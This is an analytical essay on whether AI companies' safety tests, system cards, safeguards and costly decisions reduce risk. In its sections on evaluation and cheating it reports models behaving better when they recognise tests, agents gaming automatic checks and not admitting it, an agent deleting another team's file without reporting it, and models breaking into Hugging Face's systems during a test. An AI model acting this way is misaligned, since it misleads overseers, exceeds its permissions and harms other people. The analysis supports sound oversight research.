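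If the critics are right about the wording, the cybersecurity classification alone triggered the requirement, and OpenAI broke its rule regardless of what it had meant to write. That would be policy-practice decoupling. If OpenAI is right, whether it broke the rule depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not reliably measure. It may have had other grounds for thinking that the model lacked this ability, but it still relied on an exemption without a robust test to show that the exemption applied. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, the company would treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

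The case resembles Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which managers can benefit from not knowing how their projects are doing. A rule that applies only when a test finds a dangerous ability gives a company less reason to develop the test. Gallagher doesn't show that OpenAI deliberately avoided developing such a test, and long-range autonomy is difficult to measure. OpenAI also published the passage its critics used against it, which a company determined to hide the problem would have left out. The accusation is that OpenAI broke a promise, so it doesn't establish that the missing safeguards would have prevented any harm.

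No independent body could settle the disagreement before the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject its internal safety group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. California now requires frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a court may eventually have to interpret an ambiguous sentence in one of them.

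## Do the safety tests and safeguards that AI companies publish reduce risk?

Companies that run the tests they promised may still have a problem of means-ends decoupling if the tests measure the wrong thing. Many of the results they publish are scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. In 2024 Ren and colleagues investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. If the benchmarks don't, a company could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise, and announce progress on safety without having worked on it.

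### What do safety benchmarks measure?

Ren and colleagues used a simple method:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary ability tests, such as maths and general knowledge. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. This gives each model a single capabilities score.
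3. Rank the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, where higher means safer. Spearman's correlation measures how well the rankings agree, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse order.

Here is an invented example with four models and two ability tests.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
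| A | 40 | 50 | −1.84 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 70 | −0.13 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 0.13 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 1.84 | 60 | 70 |

When scores on two ability tests tend to rise together, the method weights the tests equally, so the capabilities score is the sum of the rescaled scores divided by √2. The correlation between the capabilities score and a safety score is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two scores. For truthfulness, only models B and C swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 80%. For resistance to misuse, Σd² is 10 and the correlation is zero. A company could probably raise its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but it would have to do something else to improve resistance to misuse.

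The real study used 12 ability tests and 26 chat models. The capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores on those tests. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
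| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

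The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks look much like more ability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general ability.

A high correlation means that a better score is weak evidence of any particular effort on safety. The improvement can still be useful, since a chatbot that repeats fewer medical misconceptions is less likely to mislead a patient, even if it improved only because its maker used more computing power. A high correlation also doesn't show that a safety technique failed, because it comes from comparing 26 different models, not from applying the technique to one of them. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

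The negative correlations are more worrying. More capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so a company could truthfully report better scores for ethics and truthfulness while its models became more dangerous. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies report such scores partly for public relations, especially under public or regulatory pressure. They didn't measure motives, but they criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results from one part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety. The benchmark's designers had included that part only for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities.

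These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and are a poor guide to models released in 2026 because correlations change as companies adopt new training methods. Researchers built ANLI, one of the tests in the study, from examples that fooled the best language models at the time, but by 2024 its correlation with capabilities was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended that developers of new safety benchmarks report this correlation and that researchers keep rechecking it.

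### What can a system card show?

A company usually publishes its test results in a system card. A good card explains which tests the company ran, under what conditions, and what went wrong. Critics can use these details to hold the company to its commitments. The Midas Project, for example, used OpenAI's own safety report to accuse the company of breaking its safety framework. But a card can also describe a weak test thoroughly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a way to score how completely developers report their tests. It identifies safetywashing as a risk, because developers might treat a high score for documentation as evidence that the tests were rigorous.

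Documentation is often incomplete too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, an older and usually shorter kind of report, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Many mentioned safety evaluations, but few described them in depth. The sample included many kinds of model, so it is weak evidence about frontier companies in particular. The format may be partly responsible for the gaps. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card template had no dedicated structure for reporting safety tests.

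According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards focus on the model and leave out the system around it, including access controls and logging. A reader might learn how a model answered chemistry questions but not whether anyone would notice if someone stole the model. A card with this gap can't support a claim that the whole system is safe.

If a company publishes its card after releasing the model, as critics suspect Google did with Deep Think, customers have to decide whether to use the model before they can read about its risks. Even a card published on release day comes too late for outsiders to object before the release.

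### Why does a test lose value when a model recognises it?

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves much the same way in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of ordinary tasks, recognises a share q of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The test will then show misbehaviour at this rate:

observed rate = r × (1 − q)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, except in tests it recognises, where it always behaves well. If it recognises half of the tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the observed rate falls to 1%. The company could report that misbehaviour had fallen by four-fifths, although the model treats real users the same as before.

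A model can behave better in tests without planning to deceive anyone, because training that rewards good behaviour in artificial situations may teach it to behave well only in those situations. The effect is similar to nursing homes adding staff for an inspection, except that nobody has to decide to do it. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model treats the test as a harmless exercise and does something it wouldn't do when real people could get hurt.

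Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model might still detect that it is being tested. Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, or check a sample of what the model does for real users. Real use provides better evidence, but usually only the company can see it.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

Test results also mislead when a model satisfies the automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to as little as 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions.

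Kouremetis notes that Anthropic reported near-perfect results on a cybersecurity benchmark in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 without checking for cheating. If the model passed some of the tests by cheating, the card overstated the model's hacking ability. That mistake would make people more cautious about cyberattacks, but it would also hide the separate danger that the model breaks rules to get a result.

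Estimates of cheating depend heavily on how researchers look for it. Kouremetis contrasts his figures with an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of its records from one benchmark. NIST warned that its detection tool could miss cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, addresses this by building opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that software can reliably detect when a model takes one. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

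The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage shared with other teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

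OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so a single safety grade for Google would hide large differences between its models from customers.

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also received the two highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. This is some evidence that the top-graded companies' safety measures aren't only for reputation. But their models are also among the most capable, and more capable models may cheat less because they can complete more tasks without cheating. Researchers could check this by applying Ren and colleagues' method to the 20 models that Gray Swan tested.

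A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may not hold for a team, either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so they could publish a rate that is accurate for agents tested alone but far too low for agents in practice.

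### Does finding more software flaws make people safer?

Companies often publicise how much safety work they have done because it is easier to count than harm prevented. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows how different the two can be. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, so that they can repair important software before attackers get similar models. In May, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. But attackers can use a flaw until somebody fixes it and users install the update.

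Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
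| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers directly, which may contain false alarms.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count from the security firm VulnCheck, which found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while the 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws reported.

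Anthropic can't fix most of these flaws by itself because it doesn't control the software. A maintainer has to confirm the problem, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time. Organisations that control their own code have been much quicker. Anthropic says Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. It also says businesses used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

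AI can't yet reliably remove this bottleneck. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well two frontier models repaired six serious software flaws under various conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the software behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, but the results suggest that skilled people still have to check the repairs.

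Anthropic controls how many reports of security flaws it sends and how carefully it checks them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports he had examined weren't security flaws and that six were low-severity flaws. By contrast, Anthropic's figure for findings that turned out to be real is 94.2%, but it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the figure also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

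In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous. It traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. The low number is hard to interpret, because we would also expect few attacks if maintainers fixed dangerous flaws in time. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may have encouraged the harsh headline, although its counts match Anthropic's ledger.

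I don't think the low number of fixes shows that Glasswing is mainly for show. Anthropic published the figures that its critics used, and it lowered three of its totals in November after finding duplicates. It also describes patches as a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed flaws, though a slow one. The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled since May, when the Cloud Security Alliance put it at about 6%, although removing duplicates probably accounts for some of the increase.

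### Do publicised safeguards stop dangerous requests?

Independent evidence supports some safeguards. AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and some also use separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests and answers. Gray Swan tests how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get around them and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

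| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These safeguards stopped most attempts to break them in a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that resistance to such attempts did not improve with a model's general ability. If that is still true, the better results probably reflect work on safeguards and not just larger models.

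Contests like this one are also more demanding than a fixed list of attacks, because participants can adapt when an attempt fails. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security, citing earlier Gray Swan contests in which participants eventually broke every agent's safeguards.

A safeguard that stops 97% of attempts may deter a casual user but still fail against a determined one, unless the company also notices repeated attempts and cuts them off. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. At 6.2%, the chance would be 96%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure and companies can block suspicious accounts, so these figures only illustrate the effect of persistence.

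Someone who gets past a safeguard may get a wrong answer, and would still need materials and skill to make a weapon. Gray Swan's figures measure only how well each company protects its own model. Attackers can switch models, so the public's risk also depends on the least protected model that is capable enough to help them.

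## Do costly safety decisions show that a company is reducing risk?

The cost of a safety decision may show that an AI company is sincere, but it doesn't show that the decision makes anyone safer. Holding back a model it could sell usually costs a company much more than a filter that blocks dangerous requests. When a company delays a model, restricts who can use it or turns down a contract, people naturally see this as evidence that the company cares about safety.

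Even as evidence of sincerity, a safety decision should be judged by its cost minus any benefits to the company, because a costly act distinguishes careful companies only if careless ones would find it too expensive. Suppose delaying a model loses a company $300 million in sales but attracts customers and recruits worth $250 million. The net cost is $50 million, which a careless company might also pay to improve its image. If the benefits were worth $350 million, a company that cared only about money would delay the model too.

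Anthropic openly expects such benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says almost always become more interested in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some candidates praise a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care. But if Amodei is right, Anthropic could want credit for a safety measure partly because that credit persuades other companies to adopt it.

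### What did Anthropic's six-week delay cost?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to protect the company's model weights better and improve its models' alignment.

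Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These decisions take up skilled people's time and may reduce Anthropic's lead. But it kept selling its existing models and continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

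The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For a company worth about $1 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $70 billion.

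The $70 billion rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, but it is not good evidence that they rewarded it. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which could also have moved the price. Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks, too short for a reliable event study.

Anthropic also had reason to improve its reputation among people who worry about AI. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay might win back some of these critics and help Anthropic keep staff who agree with them. It came after the share sale was complete, so it couldn't have raised the price investors paid in the offering, but founders and employees who still own shares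 benefit if the price rises.

### Did six weeks buy only three days?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much the six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. While they wait, its staff can improve their methods with help from existing models and apply them to the delayed run.

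The estimate covers when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic will be. In an invented example, a thief has a 4% chance of stealing the next model under the security Anthropic had in November, and the extra work reduces that to 3%. The risk of theft falls by a quarter, even if the dangerous model arrives only three days later. If the work achieves nothing, the delay provides little beyond those three days.

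Some of the benefit would also come from moving the staff, which Anthropic could have done without delaying anything. The delay itself helps only with work that has to be finished before training starts or soon afterwards. Security work probably qualifies, because better security doesn't help once someone has stolen the model. It is less clear that alignment work does, since developers do much of it after pretraining.

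Anthropic announced another measure that sounds smaller. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be slightly worse. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

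The two-week wait has a larger modelled effect than the six-week delay because it would apply to every new frontier model rather than once. People who judged the measures by length would rank them in the wrong order. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up research, and on companies keeping up a practice that Anthropic has only promised to try.

Some critics think the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near a cliff. Amodei himself recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland welcomed the wait as practice but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement.

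### Does holding back a dangerous model protect people?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

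That result could mean that the staged release gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. Two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a model of the same size in August, so OpenAI could not have kept the ability from others for long.

Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and released it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing to give them a head start over attackers. This time there is independent evidence of danger. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to break into the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

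Anthropic gave up sales to ordinary customers when it restricted the model. But the restriction also attracted a great deal of attention to the company for having a model too powerful to sell freely, and gave large organisations a reason to work with it. The restriction would have cost less if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many customers anyway. To work out the net cost, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic could have sold and at what profit.

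The protection depends on how defenders use their head start. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are good evidence that some users are safer, but by early November maintainers of open-source software had patched few of the flaws Anthropic had reported. By then OpenAI had released Astra, which it rated Critical for cyberattacks. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Rojas lists as publicly available.

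The head start therefore lasted months, and much of the repair work was still unfinished. The later models came with safeguards, so an attacker could not necessarily use their full abilities. Anthropic's restriction probably reduced risk for organisations that acted quickly, while those that depended on slower maintainers benefited less.

### What did Anthropic lose by refusing the Pentagon?

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. After Anthropic lost its contract, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which could also discourage military contractors from doing business with it. The designation was probably a bigger threat than the loss of the contract, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion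 in the second quarter alone, according to *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

In August a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

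Of Anthropic's three decisions, its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence of sincerity. A company that didn't care about the disputed uses would have found it much easier to accept. The refusal brought publicity, and many people downloaded Claude in the following days, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it risked a fight with the government.

The refusal's effect on safety is harder to judge. It kept the Pentagon from using Claude under terms Anthropic considered unsafe, but the Pentagon turned to OpenAI instead, under an agreement that Altman said had its own limits. If the Pentagon accepted those limits because Anthropic had drawn attention to them, the refusal may have helped even though Anthropic lost the work. If the limits are weak, the Pentagon may be able to use OpenAI's models for what Anthropic refused to allow.

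The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage other companies from imposing limits. A developer that keeps some control over its model can stop a customer from misusing it, but the majority treated that kind of control as a danger to the customer. A company that wants government contracts might therefore give up that control.

### Why did OpenAI pause its training?

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 followed a serious failure. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal test of their hacking abilities in July. Yang's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* reports that researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but had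 not used them in this test because it had underestimated the model.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, for the newest models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, so OpenAI may not have lost many sales immediately.

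OpenAI's new monitoring could cost more than the pause over time. Liu reports that monitoring a model in training or testing takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. Because this expense recurs with every run, it is better evidence of continuing effort than a pause that has already ended.

Some people online suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for training that had gone badly. OpenAI did have commercial problems to explain. Its revenue rose by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was so far behind Anthropic. These problems also made pausing riskier, since OpenAI could fall further behind. The break-in gave it a clear safety reason to stop, but outsiders can't tell whether the largest run had other problems.

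### Does danger sell?

Some critics think companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) summarises this argument before rejecting it: a model smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to help your business. Others suspect the companies want rules that would keep out competitors.

*Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) focuses on regulation. Amodei had called in September for AI companies to slow down, but Legum described Amodei's proposals as "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Legum quotes the investor Roger McNamee, who argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking about cheaper competitors just before their planned share offerings, and wanted the government to ban open-source rivals in the name of safety.

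Legum wrote before Anthropic announced the delay and the latest staff moves, so his complaint that the company wasn't slowing down is now weaker. The timing of the share offerings is ambiguous. Anthropic listed about two months after Amodei's first essay, as McNamee's theory would predict. But on 11 September Altman dropped OpenAI's plan to go public in 2026, citing everything that was happening with AI safety. Investors' disappointment with OpenAI's growth might have been another reason to wait.

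The advertising argument is strongest when the ability that makes a model dangerous is also the one customers want. A bank that reads about Mythos Preview's ability to find hidden flaws in software can see why criminals would want the model and why its own security team should pay for it. The bank learns little about the product's usefulness from a warning that AI might cause human extinction, and such a warning gives legislators a reason to restrict the company.

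Alexander's main reply is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He also points to people who left AI companies to warn about them, some of whom risked losing millions of dollars in shares. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

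This is strong evidence that company leaders did not invent the danger to sell shares. But a company could still choose when to issue a warning, or which remedy to propose, with its own interests in mind. Someone can sincerely fear a technology and still notice that a certain law would hurt a competitor more. The sceptics have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders who want to avoid regulation are promoting the claim that safety warnings are a trick.

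Amodei replies that Anthropic has spoken about the risks and supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". He later added that it had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost, but says it has also done things he found deeply disappointing.

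One of his examples is a draft AI bill from Anthropic that leaked before the share offering. He thought it was not clearly better than passing no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the company may have changed its position after the criticism. Leaks like this are useful because they show what a company proposes when it doesn't expect the public to read the proposal.

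The companies' own employees are another audience. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. So many signatures make it less likely that the warnings are just a sales strategy, but they also give executives a reason to show employees that the company is being careful.

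### What evidence would tell these explanations apart?

Anthropic will soon have to decide whether to start its delayed run. If it extends the delay because its security isn't ready, while rivals release better models, it will be hard to argue that it acted mainly for show. Starting in January could mean that the work succeeded or that the company gave in to competition. Publishing its security and alignment targets in advance would help people tell which. The number of reassigned staff still doing safety work a year later would also be informative.

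Measuring the effect on risk would require different evidence. Anthropic could let outside testers try to steal a dummy file, protected in the same way as its models, before and after the extra security work. For Mythos Preview, the most useful comparison is between the flaws defenders fixed during their head start and the flaws attackers exploited once they had similar tools. In the Pentagon case, the public would need to know what OpenAI's contract prohibits and who can check whether the Pentagon complies.

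To test whether companies use warnings about danger to sell products and shares, researchers could check whether these warnings are more frequent before product launches and share offerings than at other times. They could also check who would have to pay for the rules a company proposes. Support for an expensive rule that applied only to the largest developers would be hard to explain as an attempt to shut out small competitors.

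OpenAI's monitoring may be the easiest to test, because the company aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding suspicious activity. Evaluators with enough access could stage a harmless break-in during a training run, without warning the staff who monitor for break-ins, and time how long they take to respond.

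## Which AI risks does reputation cover, and which does it neglect?

An AI company can face outrage within hours when its chatbot makes an obscene picture, but the public may never learn that a thief copied one of its models. The coverage ratio, which is the reputational loss a company expects from causing a harm divided by the damage to everyone else, should therefore differ widely between AI risks. It is high when people notice the harm, can trace it to the company and stop buying from it, which they are more likely to do if the victims are customers like them.

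The table applies this reasoning to nine kinds of risk. Nobody has measured the ratio for any of them, so the entries are rough judgements.

| Risk | Would people notice? | Could they trace it to the company? | Who suffers? | Predicted protection | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sexual output | Quickly, if users share it | Easily | Users and the people pictured | Strong | xAI restricted Grok's image editing within weeks |
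| Harm to children and distressed users | Often only after a tragedy | Chat records help, though the cause may be disputed | Customers and their families | Strong once a case is public | OpenAI added parental controls and age prediction |
| Loss of privacy | A leak, yes; quiet misuse of data, rarely | Usually, for a leak | Mostly customers | Strong for leaks, weak otherwise | Google DeepMind published research on privacy and security |
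| Cyber misuse | The attack, often | Rarely to one model | Customers and strangers | Moderate | Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations |
| Biological misuse | A large attack, certainly | With difficulty | Mostly strangers | Weak for the size of the harm | Leading companies test models and block dangerous requests |
| Theft of model weights | Perhaps never | With difficulty | Strangers, and the company itself | Weak from reputation, stronger from self-interest | Most disclose little; Anthropic delayed training partly to improve security |
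| Failures during internal deployment | Only if they spread or staff speak out | Yes, once known | Staff and outsiders | Weak | OpenAI extended its monitoring |
| Loss of control | Perhaps too late | Perhaps | Everyone | Weak for the size of the harm | Leading companies do a lot of research but get low grades |
| Job loss and other diffuse harms | Slowly | Rarely to one company | Mostly strangers | Very weak | Some research, little obvious protection |

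The predictions are fairly accurate for sexual images, harm to teenagers and job loss. They are poor for biological misuse and loss of control, because the leading companies have worked harder on those risks than concern for their reputation seems to explain.

### How quickly did xAI change Grok?

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to alter photographs of real people to show them in little clothing. Grok's account on X shared the results, so anyone could see them and tell which product had made them. A study by the research group AI Forensics, described in Computer Weekly, drew on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. Regulators also received reports of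 sexualised images of children.

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, says it contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect the same day the investigation opened, according to a photo caption in Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). On 14 January, nine days after Ofcom's first contact and nearly three weeks after the start of the period that AI Forensics studied, xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

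The details of the change help separate legal pressure from reputational pressure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* reports that the limit on editing photographs applied to all users, including paying ones. But according to Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing amid concerns*, xAI blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such images are illegal. It still allowed them elsewhere despite the outrage, so xAI seems to have based the scope of that restriction on the law.

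Reputation is a better explanation for the editing limit, which apparently applied even where no law required it. But a single rule is also simpler to run, and xAI may have expected more governments to act. *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) reports that Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater. Ofcom's powers over the chatbot itself were less certain, and in February it publicly explained the limits of British law on AI chatbots.

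Customers alone probably didn't force xAI to restrict explicit images in Grok, since the people requesting them were getting what they asked for and the people in the photographs were often somebody else. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the restrictions followed a global backlash against the AI-edited images. The backlash may have mattered mainly because it brought in governments. If so, law and reputation worked together here, because regulators might have taken much longer to notice a harm that people couldn't see.

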